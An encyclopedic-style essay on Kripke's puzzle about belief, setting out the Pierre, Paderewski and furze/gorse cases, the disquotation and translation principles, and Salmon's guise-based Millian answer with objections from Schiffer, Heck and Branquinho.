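# Contradictory beliefs about one thing known under two names: Kripke's puzzle, rational belief and what AI systems say they believe

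## Kripke's cases and the principles that produce the puzzle

Kripke's puzzle about belief is a problem in the philosophy of language about people who know one thing under two names without realising that it is one thing. Such a person can sincerely accept a sentence containing one name and reject the matching sentence containing the other. In *A Puzzle About Belief*, the American philosopher and logician Saul Kripke (1979) argued that in such cases the ordinary ways of working out what people believe from what they say give unacceptable results. He offered no solution. Philosophers have since proposed many, but they still disagree about which of the ordinary assumptions to reject.

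The puzzle grew out of an older one about names, and most of the vocabulary comes from there.

### Frege's problem

"Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" an old name for the morning star. Both are the planet Venus, so the names are *coreferential*, meaning that they stand for the same thing. Anyone can know that Hesperus is Hesperus without observing the sky, but it took astronomical observation to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. The German logician Gottlob Frege asked in 1892 how the two sentences could differ so much if each name only stands for Venus.

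The difficulty gets worse with *belief reports* (or belief ascriptions), which are statements of the form "S believes that p", whoever makes them. Classical logic has a rule of substitution, which says that if a is b, then "b" can replace "a" in a true sentence and the sentence will stay true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives an example where the rule causes no trouble. Istanbul is Constantinople, and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople does too. But Superman is Clark Kent, and Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly. By the same rule, she believes that Clark Kent can fly, which seems plainly false. She doesn't draw that conclusion herself because she doesn't know that they are the same person, but this doesn't explain how a rule of logic could lead from two truths to a falsehood.

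*Millianism*, named after John Stuart Mill, looks especially vulnerable here. It is the view that a name contributes only its bearer to the proposition a sentence expresses. A *proposition* is what a speaker says with a sentence, and a belief is true or false because the proposition believed is. How finely to divide propositions is part of the dispute. Cicero and Tully are the same Roman orator, so for a Millian "Cicero was lazy" and "Tully was lazy" express one proposition. On the *Russellian view*, the objects of beliefs about individuals are propositions that contain the individuals themselves. Together, the two views seem to imply that anyone who believes that Cicero was lazy also believes that Tully was.

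Frege held that a name also has a *sense*, a part of its content that can differ between two names for one thing. On the usual reading, the sense is some property that singles out the bearer. One speaker may think of Aristotle as the teacher of Alexander the Great, another as the philosopher from Stagira who studied with Plato. If "Cicero" and "Tully" differ in sense, two sentences that differ only in these names can express different propositions, and a person can believe one and deny the other without a logical error. Philosophers who want a neutral term use *guise* for any way of thinking of a thing or a proposition.

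Belief reports long seemed to be decisive evidence for Frege. Williamson, in *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles*, describes a broad consensus that some version of sense explained them. Kripke had already weakened a parallel objection to Mill, based on necessity. In *Naming and Necessity* he argued that a name refers to the same thing whether people are talking about what happened or what might have happened. If so, there is no possible situation in which Hesperus is not Phosphorus, and one name can replace the other after "necessarily" without changing whether the sentence is true. The objection from belief remained. Sider, in *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, calls the result a quandary, with Kripke's arguments favouring Mill and belief reports favouring Frege.

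The Fregean explanation does not cover every case, though. Most people can say only that Cicero was "a famous Roman orator", and those who have heard of Tully will say the same of him. Many people would identify both Feynman and Gell-Mann only as a leading theoretical physicist. Kripke points out that these speakers can still wonder whether the names belong to one man or two, and can accept "Cicero was bald" while rejecting "Tully was bald". They attach the same information to both names, so a difference in that information cannot explain why they accept one sentence and reject the other.

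### Pierre

Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a famous distant city called "Londres", and based on what he hears, he says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an ugly part of London, which he rarely leaves. His neighbours speak no French, so he learns English directly from them, as a child would, without a dictionary or translation. He learns that the city he lives in is called "London". Unimpressed by it, he assents to "London is not pretty". He still says "Londres est jolie" as firmly as ever, because he assumes that the two names belong to two cities.

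Inferring from what Pierre says whether he believes that London is pretty takes a few assumptions. These are so obvious that people rarely state them, but Kripke states three.

According to the *disquotation principle*, if a normal speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p", then they believe that p. "Normal" means that the speaker uses the words in the standard way. "On reflection" excludes slips and momentary confusion, and "sincerely" excludes lying, acting and irony. The principle also excludes sentences with words like "you", since a person who assents to "You are wonderful" need not think that the reader is wonderful. In *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, Salmon adds "under normal circumstances" to exclude cases such as hypnosis.

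According to the *strengthened disquotation principle*, a normal speaker who is not reticent will be disposed to assent to "p", sincerely and on reflection, if and only if the speaker believes that p. The plain principle lets a reporter infer belief from assent. The strengthened one also lets the reporter infer lack of belief from lack of assent, as long as the speaker is not holding back out of shyness or a wish for secrecy.

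The *translation principle*: if a sentence is true in its language, any translation of it is true in the other language.

With the plain disquotation principle and translation, the first result takes five lines.

- (a) Pierre, a normal French speaker, sincerely and on reflection assents to "Londres est jolie".
- (b) By disquotation in French: Pierre croit que Londres est jolie.
- (c) By translation: Pierre believes that London is pretty.
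- (d) Pierre, by now a normal English speaker, sincerely and on reflection assents to "London is not pretty".
- (e) By disquotation in English: Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

So Pierre has contradictory beliefs. The strengthened principle, applied to his English, adds three more lines.

- (f) Pierre is not reticent, and he has no disposition to assent to "London is pretty".
- (g) By the strengthened principle: Pierre does not believe that London is pretty.
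- (h) Lines (c) and (g) contradict each other.

Lines (c) and (e) could both be true of someone in an unfortunate position, but (c) and (g) contradict each other, so anyone who asserts both about Pierre contradicts themselves. Whether a believer is incoherent is therefore a separate question from whether the reports of his beliefs can all be true, though the two are easy to confuse.

A variant of the story separates these. Suppose Pierre's neighbours think that people who never leave their own quarter shouldn't judge the whole city, and he agrees, so when asked in English, he has no opinion. Line (e) then drops out and the derivation no longer gives him contradictory beliefs, but (f) still holds and the reporter still ends up with (c) and (g).

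Salmon presents the second result as a proof that, given the facts of the story, the strengthened principle for English, the plain principle for French and the translation principle cannot all hold. He also distinguishes the question of whether Pierre believes that London is pretty from the question of whether he disbelieves it, meaning that he believes London is not pretty. Kripke concentrates on the first question, but an answer to one does not automatically answer the other.

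A quicker route to the reporter's contradiction needs only the plain principle and the supposition that a logically competent person never believes both p and not-p after reflection. Pierre's assent to "London is not pretty" then shows that he does not believe that London is pretty, and line (c) shows that he does. Much of the dispute in the later literature is over whether the supposition is true of someone in Pierre's position.

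Why not just drop one of the beliefs? Kripke goes through the options.

Before he learned English, Pierre was no different from any other Frenchman who had heard good things about London. If we now say that he never believed London was pretty, then what any monolingual believes depends on their later travels. He also does not seem to have stopped believing it, since he still repeats everything he ever said in French and insists that he has not changed his mind.

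It is just as hard to deny that he has the belief he expresses in English, that London is not pretty. Suppose an electric shock wiped out his French and all his memories of France. He would then be exactly like his neighbours, who surely believe that London is not pretty. A shock that only destroys memories cannot give him a new belief, so he must have had this one already. Denying him both beliefs is open to both objections.

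The remaining option is to say that Pierre holds both beliefs. Kripke objects that Pierre may be a leading logician. Anyone can in principle notice and correct his own contradictory beliefs, but Pierre cannot do this by logic alone, because he lacks a piece of information.

Kripke sharpens the puzzle with a variant in which Pierre had said in French only that if New York is pretty, London is too. Pierre now says in English that London is not pretty. As we usually report beliefs, he holds both premises of a simple argument that New York is not pretty. Yet he cannot draw that conclusion, and because he takes "Londres" and "London" to name different cities, he would commit a fallacy if he did.

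Kripke asks whether Pierre believes that *London* is pretty. He accepts that Pierre thinks the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and the city he calls "London" is not, but he objects that this description does not answer the question. People report each other's beliefs in "that"-clauses all the time, and a theory of such reports has to say whether "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true, even if some readers will feel that a complete description of the facts ought to be enough.

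### Paderewski, furze and gorse

Kripke's further cases are meant to rule out two obvious explanations of the puzzle about Pierre. One is that he learned different facts about "Londres" and "London", and the other is that he learned them in different languages.

Suppose that Pierre never visits England and associates the same properties with "Londres" and "London": capital of England, home of Buckingham Palace, where the Queen lives. Even if he believes that these properties single out one city, he can still think that the names refer to different cities. He learned the facts about "Londres" in terms of "Angleterre" and "le Palais de Buckingham", which he pronounces in the French way, and he can suppose that Angleterre and England are two countries with two palaces. The problem with the city's names therefore arises again for the names in the descriptions. A description theorist would need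 to reach a level of properties that can be specified without further names, and Kripke sees no convincing reason to think that there is one.

The puzzle might instead come from the principle of translation. One could refuse to translate "Londres" as "London", but every student of French learns that translation, and any replacement word would raise the same problem. Only a ban on translating names at all might work. An English speaker could then say only that Pierre believes that *Londres* is pretty, mixing two languages. The ban would also have to cover some common nouns. Someone who learned "lapin" in France and "rabbit" in England, from different animals, might suspect that the words named two similar species, and then "lapin" could not be translated as "rabbit" either.

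The ban would not work anyway, because the puzzle also arises for Peter, who speaks only English. He learns the name "Paderewski" as that of a famous pianist, and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". Later he hears of a Polish nationalist leader and prime minister called Paderewski. Peter has a low opinion of politicians' musical gifts, so he assumes that there were two men of that name and, speaking of the statesman, assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent". In fact, the pianist and the statesman were the same man. The case involves only one language and one name, and the disquotation principle on its own implies that Peter has contradictory beliefs.

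An objector can say that "Paderewski" is ambiguous in Peter's private dialect. Kripke considers this in a note and thinks it only moves the difficulty. Before Peter heard of the politician, he used the name just as anyone who knew only the musician would. His later use, taken by itself, matches that of anyone who knows only the politician. It is hard to see why a reporter should refuse to take him at his word in either case.

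Kripke uses furze and gorse to challenge a different explanation, that such cases arise only where two expressions differ in meaning. "Furze" and "gorse" are two English words for the same spiny shrub, and people normally count them as synonyms. Kripke observes that a speaker could learn each of them properly and still wonder whether they name one kind of plant or two. In Williamson's version, a speaker called Penny learns "furze" from samples with bright green needles and yellow flowers, and "gorse" from samples with dull brown needles and no flowers. The reports "Penny believes that furze has yellow flowers" and "Penny believes that gorse has yellow flowers" are built in the same way out of words with the same meanings. On the standard assumption that the meanings of the parts and their arrangement fix the meaning of the whole, the reports mean the same, so one cannot be true and the other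 false. This rules out the tempting description of Penny as believing that furze has yellow flowers but not believing that gorse has.

Not every pair of synonyms produces the puzzle. Someone who assents to "Jones is a doctor" and denies "Jones is a physician" has either misunderstood a word or failed to reflect, so the disquotation principle does not apply. But Penny understands both of her words by ordinary standards, and she could not discover just by thinking about them that they name the same shrub.

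### Why Kripke does not blame substitution

The traditional argument against Mill concerned someone like Jones, who assents to "Cicero was bald" and to "Tully was not bald". By disquotation, Jones believes that Cicero was bald and that Tully was not bald. If the names are interchangeable in belief reports, Jones also believes that Cicero was not bald. On this argument, Jones is too rational to hold such contradictory beliefs, so the names cannot be interchangeable in belief reports.

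Pierre's case leads to the same absurd result through translation, without substituting one name for another on the ground that they refer to the same thing. Peter's case does not need translation either. Sider sets the two arguments side by side in numbered steps. The first four steps match almost exactly, and in Pierre's case they already contradict one another without any appeal to Mill's view of names.

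Kripke compares the traditional argument to a blunder in mathematics. Someone claims to refute a hypothesis in topology by deriving an absurdity from it, but the derivation also assumes that every condition defines a set. That assumption leads to a contradiction by itself (Russell's paradox), so the derivation doesn't show that the hypothesis is false.

Kripke adds that the ordinary principles can be used to support substitution as easily as to refute it. Hebrew has two names for Germany, roughly "Ashkenaz" and "Germaniah", and English translators render both as "Germany". A true Hebrew sentence containing "Ashkenaz" can therefore be translated into English and then back into Hebrew with "Germaniah". If translation preserves truth, the new sentence is also true, so the two names are interchangeable even in belief reports. But if a Hebrew speaker accepts a sentence with one name and rejects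 the same sentence with the other, the ordinary principles imply that the names are not interchangeable.

The argument defends Millianism but falls well short of proving it. If disquotation and translation lead to absurdity without substitution, then an absurdity derived from disquotation and substitution is poor evidence against substitution. It is not evidence for substitution either, and Kripke thinks it would be foolish to draw any conclusion about substitution given what is currently known. Williamson goes further and suspects that philosophers will have to accept that swapping the names preserves truth, however wrong it sounds.

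### The argument in numbered steps

A compact version of the puzzle makes the later positions easier to place. Constantinescu (2007), in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, gives it in eleven lines and credits it to "Sosa". This is probably David Sosa rather than his better-known namesake Ernest, since The Logic Museum lists a 1996 paper on the puzzle by David Sosa in its bibliography. Lightly reworded, it runs:

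1. Pierre is rational.
2. Pierre, on reflection, assents to "Londres est jolie".
3. "London is pretty" is a translation of "Londres est jolie".
4. Pierre, on reflection, assents to "London is not pretty".
5. Pierre believes that London is pretty. (From 2 and 3, by disquotation.)
6. Pierre believes that London is not pretty. (From 4, by disquotation.)
7. Pierre believes that London is pretty and Pierre believes that London is not pretty. (From 5 and 6.)
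8. If Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not, he has contradictory beliefs.
9. Pierre has contradictory beliefs. (From 7 and 8.)
10. If Pierre has contradictory beliefs, he is not rational.
11. Pierre is not rational. (From 9 and 10.)

Line 11 contradicts line 1. Lines 1, 2 and 4 are stipulations of the story, so a solution has to reject line 3, 8 or 10, or one of the inferences.

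Constantinescu was replying to Jesse Steinberg, who rejects line 10 and holds that Pierre is rational even though he believes a contradiction. *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* calls this a popular response and cites Salmon as an example. Constantinescu rejects line 3, at least for Pierre's French. *Translating Utterances, Reporting Beliefs* notes the obvious objection that Pierre uses "Londres" just as his compatriots do. Fregeans can accept the translation and reject line 8, arguing that what Pierre believes under one sense does not contradict what he believes under another.

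Others reject an earlier step in the argument. If sincere assent is not always enough for belief, the step to line 5 or to line 6 fails, and Pierre lacks a belief he seems to express. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* lists J. I. Biro among those who think Kripke misapplies disquotation, and J. G. Moore as holding that its use must be sensitive to context. Contextualists about belief reports hold that the truth of "Pierre believes that London is pretty" depends on which guise matters in the conversation. They can accept line 5 in one conversation and line 6 in another without combining them in line 7.

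All eleven lines concern Pierre's coherence. None uses the strengthened principle, so rejecting line 10 does not by itself resolve the reporter's contradictory conclusions that Pierre believes London is pretty and that he does not. Salmon deals with this problem separately. He regards the plain disquotation principle as true in virtue of the meanings of its words, but takes Pierre's story to be a straightforward counterexample to its converse, because Pierre believes that London is pretty even though he will not assent to the English sentence. Williamson's view of Penny also conflicts with the converse, since it implies that she believes that gorse has yellow flowers although she declines to say so. He accepts that he must then explain why competent speakers so readily deny that she believes this. On Salmon's reading, Kripke instead leans towards holding that the disputed instances of disquotation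 are neither true nor false in these cases, so that the question whether Pierre believes that London is pretty would have no answer.

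## The view that Pierre rationally believes a contradiction

Nathan Salmon holds that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that London is not pretty, and is nevertheless fully rational. This answer fits the Millian view, on which "Londres" and "London" contribute the same city to what Pierre accepts. In accepting the French sentence and rejecting the English one, he therefore accepts and rejects the same proposition. Kripke considered this answer and thought it plainly wrong, because a leading logician would never let contradictory beliefs pass. Salmon (1989), in *Illogical Belief*, replies that logic cannot help someone who fails to recognise a proposition when he meets it again. The reply depends on an analysis of belief from his book *Frege's Puzzle* (1986).

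### Belief under a guise

"Pierre believes that London is pretty" looks like a statement about two things, a person and a proposition. Salmon agrees that it is, but he explains the relation between them by means of a third thing, the guise under which the person takes the proposition. He writes BEL(A, p, x) for the relation that holds when a believer A inwardly assents to a proposition p, taking it under guise x. Belief then comes to this:

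A person A believes a proposition p if and only if there is some guise x such that A grasps p by means of x and BEL(A, p, x) holds.

One such guise is enough. A may grasp the same proposition under several others and assent to it under none of them.

Salmon says little about what guises are and instead defines them by a condition. If a fully rational person takes conflicting attitudes to p and to q, that person must be taking p and q under different guises, even if they are in fact one proposition. A sentence is usually enough to identify a guise, which is the way the person takes the proposition when it is put in those words. The condition makes guises useful for describing Pierre, but it also means that they can't be evidence that he is rational, so Salmon relies on the story for that evidence.

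The same apparatus gives him a notion of *withholding* belief:

A person withholds belief from a proposition if and only if there is some guise under which they grasp the proposition but do not believe it.

Not believing p is a stronger condition than withholding belief from it, since it requires that A assent to p under no guise. Someone who assents to p under one guise but not under another both believes p and withholds belief from it. Withholding can be either disbelief or suspended judgement. Salmon (1995), in *Being of Two Minds*, defines doubt as either of these, so a person can believe and doubt the same proposition at the same time.

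Now let p be the proposition that London is pretty. Let F be the guise under which Pierre takes p when he hears "Londres est jolie", and E the guise under which he takes it when he hears "London is pretty". Let N be the guise under which he takes not-p when he hears "London is not pretty". His state is then:

- BEL(Pierre, p, F)
- BEL(Pierre, not-p, N)
- not BEL(Pierre, p, E)

By the first line, Pierre believes that London is pretty. By the second, he believes that it is not pretty, and by the third, he withholds belief that it is. He can see that what he accepts under N denies what he rejects under E, so his opinions in English are consistent. But nothing shows him that what he accepts under N also denies what he accepts under F.

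This also resolves the reporter's contradiction. On Salmon's analysis, Pierre's refusal to assent to "London is pretty" shows only that he withholds belief, which is compatible with everything he says in French. The variant in which Pierre has no opinion in English differs only in omitting the second line.

Salmon goes further and holds that Pierre believes the whole conjunction that London is pretty and London is not pretty. Pierre would presumably assent to "Londres is pretty but London is not", in the mixture of languages that Salmon calls Frenglish, and he understands the sentence. With enough reflection, he can even know that he believes the conjunction. But he does not believe that London has the property of being both pretty and not pretty. Salmon counts these as different propositions, although they are logically equivalent. London occurs twice in the conjunction, so Pierre can take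 it differently each time, but it occurs only once in the other proposition, as the bearer of an impossible property. Similarly, Pierre believes that London is prettier than London, but not that London is prettier than itself. Without this distinction the view would be much less plausible, because Pierre would believe something that no sane person could.

### The belief justification principle

Kripke's objection is hardest to answer in the New York variant. On Salmon's view, Pierre believes that London is pretty if New York is, a conditional he accepts in French, and also believes that London is not pretty. Salmon must then explain how Pierre can believe both premises, know that they entail that New York is not pretty, and still not be entitled to draw that conclusion.

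Salmon traces the objection to an assumption he calls the *belief justification principle*. Suppose a fully rational person consciously believes p and wonders whether q, realises that q is a trivial logical consequence of p, and can deduce it. According to the principle, the person would be justified in coming to believe q on the basis of p, or in giving up p if there are independent reasons not to believe q. According to a companion principle about belief closure, the person will do one or the other, given time to reflect.

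Both principles sound undeniable, and Salmon thinks that Pierre is a counterexample to both. Let p be the conjunction that London is pretty if New York is, and that London is not pretty. Pierre knows that p entails that New York is not pretty, because he sees this at once when he considers the conditional in English. He believes p because he accepts the conditional in French. He believes the same proposition that he sees has this consequence, but he mistakes it for two propositions, just as he mistakes London for two cities.

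Salmon reconstructs Kripke's main argument as follows. Pierre can see by logic alone that the propositions that London is pretty and that London is not pretty contradict each other. If he believes both, he can in principle notice that he does. But as long as he thinks there are two cities, he cannot see that he believes two propositions that contradict each other. Therefore, he does not believe both. Salmon accepts every premise but denies that the conclusion follows. Pierre can know that he believes the propositions and know that they are contradictory without being able to combine the two pieces of knowledge, because he takes one of the propositions in one way when he recognizes that he believes it and in another when he recognizes the contradiction.

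One might object that combining them is trivial, since anyone who knows that he believes p, and knows that p entails q, can surely infer that p is something that he believes and that entails q. Salmon answers that this inference applies the disputed principles again, now to beliefs about one's own beliefs, and he compares the objection to defending induction by its past successes. He is right that the objection is circular, but that doesn't show that the principles are false. A philosopher who is more certain of them than of any theory of names can still argue from them that Pierre lacks one of the beliefs.

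Salmon's better argument is that a more careful principle, stated in terms of sentences, can replace the original for nearly every purpose. Suppose that a rational person understands S and S′, and that S′ follows from S by logical form alone. If the person accepts what S expresses, taking it in the way that goes with S, they would be justified either in accepting what S′ expresses, taken in the way that goes with S′, or in ceasing to accept what S expresses in the way that goes with S. This principle covers ordinary deductions but not Pierre's, because "London is Londres" is not a truth of logic in his mixed language, and without it no rule lets him derive the conclusion about New York from his two premises.

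Peter's case is harder because he takes what "Paderewski had musical talent" expresses in one way when he is thinking of the pianist and in another when he is thinking of the statesman, so no single way of taking it goes with the sentence. Salmon concedes in a note that his principle needs further weakening to accommodate such cases, but he does not say how. It is not obvious how a principle about the logical form of sentences could treat one spelling as two names.

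### Salmon's constraints on a solution

In *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, Salmon tries to show that his answer follows from the facts of the story. He defines the terms of the disquotation principle. Normal speakers of a language take each commonplace sentence to express exactly the proposition it does express. They reflect on a sentence when they consider it carefully enough to interpret it that way. They sincerely assent to it when they assent because they believe the proposition they take it to express. These definitions logically entail that normal speakers who sincerely assent to a sentence on reflection believe the proposition it expresses. Pierre is such a speaker in both languages, so he has both beliefs.

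Any solution must therefore say that Pierre both believes and disbelieves that London is pretty. It must keep the plain disquotation principle and reject the strengthened one. It must also reject two further assumptions, both of them natural. The first is that Pierre has no contradictory beliefs if he is rational. The second is that a speaker will be disposed to assent to a sentence if he believes a proposition, is ready to reveal that belief and takes the sentence to express the proposition. Pierre meets these conditions but is not disposed to assent.

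A complete solution must also explain how these natural assumptions fail, and why Pierre cannot draw the conclusion about New York even though he is rational. Salmon's earlier analysis explains all of this with one idea, that Pierre has two guises for one proposition.

The derivation is valid, but it relies on a definition of sincere assent that includes belief, which Kripke's explanation of "sincerely" did not. Someone who doubts that Pierre has the belief his English seems to express can agree that he isn't lying but deny that he sincerely assents in Salmon's richer sense. Salmon anticipates this kind of objection and replies that people who consider carefully whether they hold an opinion, and conclude that they do, normally know it. He does not say the same of people who conclude that they lack an opinion. This asymmetry fits his analysis, on which assenting to a proposition under one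 guise is enough to show that a person believes it, but someone who refuses assent under one guise may still accept the proposition under another. So on this analysis Pierre is wrong about himself when he sincerely denies believing that London is pretty. Still, only those who accept Salmon's definition have to accept the constraints.

In the later note Salmon is also slightly less generous to Pierre. He writes that believing a contradiction normally violates even the most lenient reasonable norms of thought, and that in Pierre's circumstances the violation is "completely excused". If the violation is excused, Pierre has still broken a norm, though he is not to blame for it. That is not quite the same as having reasoned as he should.

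### Schiffer's objection

Pierre's excuse is that he doesn't know that London is Londres. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer objected to Salmon with an example of a believer who has no such excuse. Floyd knows that Clark Kent is Superman and that Lois Lane is unaware of it. He says "Lois does not realise that Clark Kent is Superman", and obviously believes it. He also believes that Lois realises that Superman is Superman. For a Russellian, that Clark Kent is Superman and that Superman is Superman are the same proposition, so Floyd believes both that Lois realises this proposition and that she doesn't.

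Schiffer relied on the constraint that a fully rational person can believe and disbelieve the same thing about an object only if he thinks of it in two ways and takes these to be ways of thinking of different objects. Pierre satisfies this constraint, but Floyd apparently does not, since he knows that there is only one man. Schiffer concluded that Salmon has to deny that Floyd believes what he says about Lois.

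Salmon does not deny this. He holds that Floyd both believes and disbelieves it, and that the constraint allows him to. Floyd rightly thinks that Superman and Clark Kent are one man, but he mistakes one proposition for two, because he thinks the fact that Superman is Superman is trivial and the fact that Clark Kent is Superman is not.

A problem would arise if Floyd also believed, of the man himself, that Lois does not realise he is Superman. Salmon suspects that Schiffer tacitly infers this from Floyd's belief about Lois, and he thinks the inference relies on the same principles that failed in Pierre's case. Floyd would not make that inference. If someone asked him about the man himself, rather than the man in one of his costumes, he should answer that Lois does realise he is Superman. Schiffer published a rejoinder, and Salmon restated his reply in *The Resilience of Illogical Belief* and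 *Constraint with Restraint*. In both he argues that believing something of an individual is just believing the proposition that contains the individual.

Salmon also thinks the objection proves too much. Sasha has learned the words "ketchup" and "catsup" from the labels on bottles. In his experience, people eat catsup with eggs at breakfast and ketchup with hamburgers at lunch, so he concludes that they are different condiments and that only one belongs on a sandwich. The philosopher Tyler Burge knows that the words are exact synonyms, but his theory of belief leads him to say that Sasha believes that ketchup is a sandwich condiment and does not believe that catsup is. Burge surely believes this, but Schiffer's argument would imply that he can't, because Burge doesn't think there are two condiments. A Fregean would have to accept this result too, since synonyms do not differ in sense.

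The example shows that Schiffer's argument is no special problem for Russellians, but it does less to make Salmon's own description of Floyd believable. Pierre is mistaken about a city, which could happen to anyone. Floyd's mistake would be about how to count propositions, and Salmon thinks nearly everyone who doesn't hold his theory is likely to share it. João Branquinho, writing from the Fregean side, finds many Millian descriptions of our attitudes manifestly implausible, especially those of attitudes to other attitudes. Floyd's belief about what Lois realises is an attitude of this kind.

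### When people deny that Lois believes

People who know the Superman story readily say that Lois does not believe that Clark can fly. If Salmon is right, this is false. Sider (1995), in *Three Problems for Richard's Theory of Belief Ascription*, describes the position, which Salmon shares with Scott Soames. On this view, Lois strictly speaking believes, and even knows, that Clark Kent is Superman. Our intuitions to the contrary concern pragmatics (what people use sentences to convey) rather than what the sentences literally say. On Salmon's account, she also believes that Superman is not Superman, because she accepts this when she hears it as "Clark Kent is not Superman".

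Salmon accepts that he must explain why competent speakers get this wrong, and he gives three reasons. First, speakers may confuse the statement that Lois does not realise that Clark Kent is Superman with the true statement that she does not realise that the sentence "Clark Kent is Superman" is true. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who know some semantics and keep the two statements apart still deny that she realises that Clark Kent is Superman. Second, speakers see Lois laugh at the suggestion and infer that she does not believe the proposition at all, but her laughter shows only that she withholds belief from it. Third, speakers customarily use belief reports to convey more than the reports literally mean. In cases of mistaken identity, "Lois believes that Clark Kent is Superman" conveys that she accepts the proposition when it is put to her in those words, which she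 does not.

Schiffer took that last part to rely on a mechanism described by the philosopher Paul Grice, in which a speaker conveys something true by saying something that everyone present knows is false. He objected that ordinary speakers do not regard "Lois does not realise that Clark Kent is Superman" as false. Salmon agrees that this objection would be decisive against such an account, but says he never held it. He compares belief reports to sentences like "Jane became pregnant and she got married", which usually conveys that the pregnancy came first. Some speakers may come to think that this order is part of the sentence's meaning, and reject the sentence as false when Jane married first. Salmon suggests that speakers similarly mistake what a belief report conveys about guises for part of its literal content. There is a separate dispute over whether anything of this sort could account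 for an outright denial.

He argues that guises are not part of the literal content. Suppose Floyd claims that Superman is mild-mannered, and Lois believes anything Floyd says about Superman. It follows that Lois believes that Superman is mild-mannered. We can infer from the premises which propositions she believes, but not how she takes them, so the conclusion would not follow if its content included how she takes this one. The argument has some weight, though an opponent could answer that "anything Floyd says" covers his way of putting things as well as the propositions.

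Salmon has a stronger argument from synonyms. In *A Millian Heir Rejects the Wages of Sinn* (1990) he argues that the apparent failure of substitution is irrelevant to the meaning of names, because synonyms produce the same appearance. Speakers are just as reluctant to swap Sasha's two words for one sauce, or Penny's two words for one shrub, in a belief report, and there the reluctance can't be due to a difference in meaning. If speakers are wrong to resist substituting "catsup", they may be making the same mistake with "Clark Kent". This removes a piece of evidence against Salmon, but his verdict on Lois is still as hard to accept, because on his theory people constantly use belief reports to mark differences that the reports do not literally express, and hardly any of them know it.

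### Whether guises are senses after all

People report beliefs largely to explain what someone does or feels, and Salmon's account of belief reports also has difficulty with these explanations. Heck (2012), in *Solving Frege's Puzzle*, describes a man called Fred who reads in the paper that Mark Twain has died and is not much affected. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens has died. Fred doesn't know that Clemens was Twain. He knows Clemens as an eccentric neighbour, is very fond of him, and is distraught at the news. The obvious explanation of his grief is that he has just come to believe that Sam Clemens has died. On Salmon's account, he already believed this, under a different guise, when he put down the newspaper.

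Salmon can still explain the change by saying that Fred now assents to the proposition under a new guise. Heck objects that ordinary speakers have no way to say this. They would say that Fred is upset because he has come to believe that Clemens has died, but on Salmon's view this explanation would be false, since a "because" statement is true only if what follows "because" is true. Heck considers it close to incoherent to make guises part of the nature of belief and then deny that ordinary belief reports contain any information about them.

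Pointing to some other belief that Fred acquired from the grocer, such as the belief that his neighbour has died, leaves us having to explain why he didn't form that belief earlier. Heck adapts this suggestion from David Braun, another defender of the Russellian view of belief reports, who has also written on credence. Fred believed all along that Clemens was his neighbour. If he also believed, from the morning on, that Clemens had died, he could have concluded then that his neighbour had died, since he was thinking clearly and had both beliefs in mind. A satisfactory explanation of why he didn't has to mention how he was thinking of the man in each belief.

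Heck concludes from this that guises must contain a way of thinking of each object, because a guise for each whole proposition is not enough to explain inference. Someone who believes that Twain was taller than Orwell, and that Orwell was taller than Joyce Carol Oates, can conclude that Twain was taller than Oates only by thinking of Orwell in the same way both times. Salmon had already written in *Frege's Puzzle* that the guise of a proposition includes the means by which one is familiar with the individuals in it. Heck asks why, then, we should not say that the object of belief is the proposition together with these ways of thinking. Heck counts as part of a belief's content whatever belongs to its representational side and helps to explain action, and so calls views like Salmon's "crypto-Fregean".

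One reply is that Salmon's guises, unlike Frege's senses, do not single out one object. According to Salmon, two people with exactly similar brains could take two different objects in the very same way. Heck does not think this difference matters much, since the philosopher Gareth Evans considered himself a Fregean even though he also gave up the idea that senses determine reference independently.

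Heck's own solution, which does without senses, offers another reply. Heck notes that even Frege's explanation would be the same if Fred swapped the senses he attaches to "Twain" and "Clemens". All that matters is whether two of his beliefs are connected, so that he can reason from one to the other without a further premise saying that they are about one man. For Heck, Fred's belief about Twain and his belief about Clemens have the same Russellian content but different connections to his other beliefs. If that is right, a Russellian can explain Fred's grief without enriching the content of what he believes. But the Russellian must then give up guises as the explanation, and accept that someone can have two separate beliefs in the same proposition.

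Graeme Forbes had pressed the charge of disguised Fregeanism in a more formal way, in a review of *Frege's Puzzle*. He argued that Salmon's theory might be a notational variant of a Fregean one. Call Salmon's propositions "states of affairs" and his guises "propositions", and his analysis becomes:

A believes that the state of affairs p obtains if and only if A believes some x that refers to p and through which A thinks of p.

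Branquinho (1990), in *Are Salmon's 'Guises' Disguised Fregean Senses?*, accepts that Salmon's and Forbes's theories use much the same machinery but denies that they are the same theory, because they disagree about whether some belief reports are true. His example is someone who sees Venus at dawn and thinks that Phosphorus is a star, and who sees it at dusk and thinks that Hesperus is a planet and not a star. On Salmon's analysis, the report "He believes that Hesperus is a star" is true. On Forbes's, it follows only that the state of affairs of Hesperus being a star is something the person believes to obtain. The ordinary report does not follow from this, and a Fregean will call it false.

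This settles the matter for belief reports, but it does not answer Heck, whose question was about belief itself. Branquinho (2014) considered claims that each of the two accounts might be a version of the other. Salmon and the Fregean can both say, in almost the same terms, that Pierre accepts one thing in one way and its denial in another. They disagree about what the words "that London is pretty" contribute to a report of his state of mind. Pierre believes a contradiction if those words stand for the bare Russellian proposition, but he may not if they stand for something that includes his way of thinking of the city.

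## The view that Pierre's two beliefs do not contradict each other

Fregeans, who reject line 8 of the numbered argument, have to say what a way of thinking is. Kripke designed several of his cases to rule out the obvious answer, that it is a description.

### Descriptions and labels

On the description theory, a speaker gives the sense of a name by answering the question "Who is that?" or "What is that?", as long as he regards the answer as defining the name. In France, Pierre might have said that Londres was the famous city where the English queen lives. In England, he would say that London is the city he lives in. These are different properties, so his two beliefs have different contents and he can hold both consistently.

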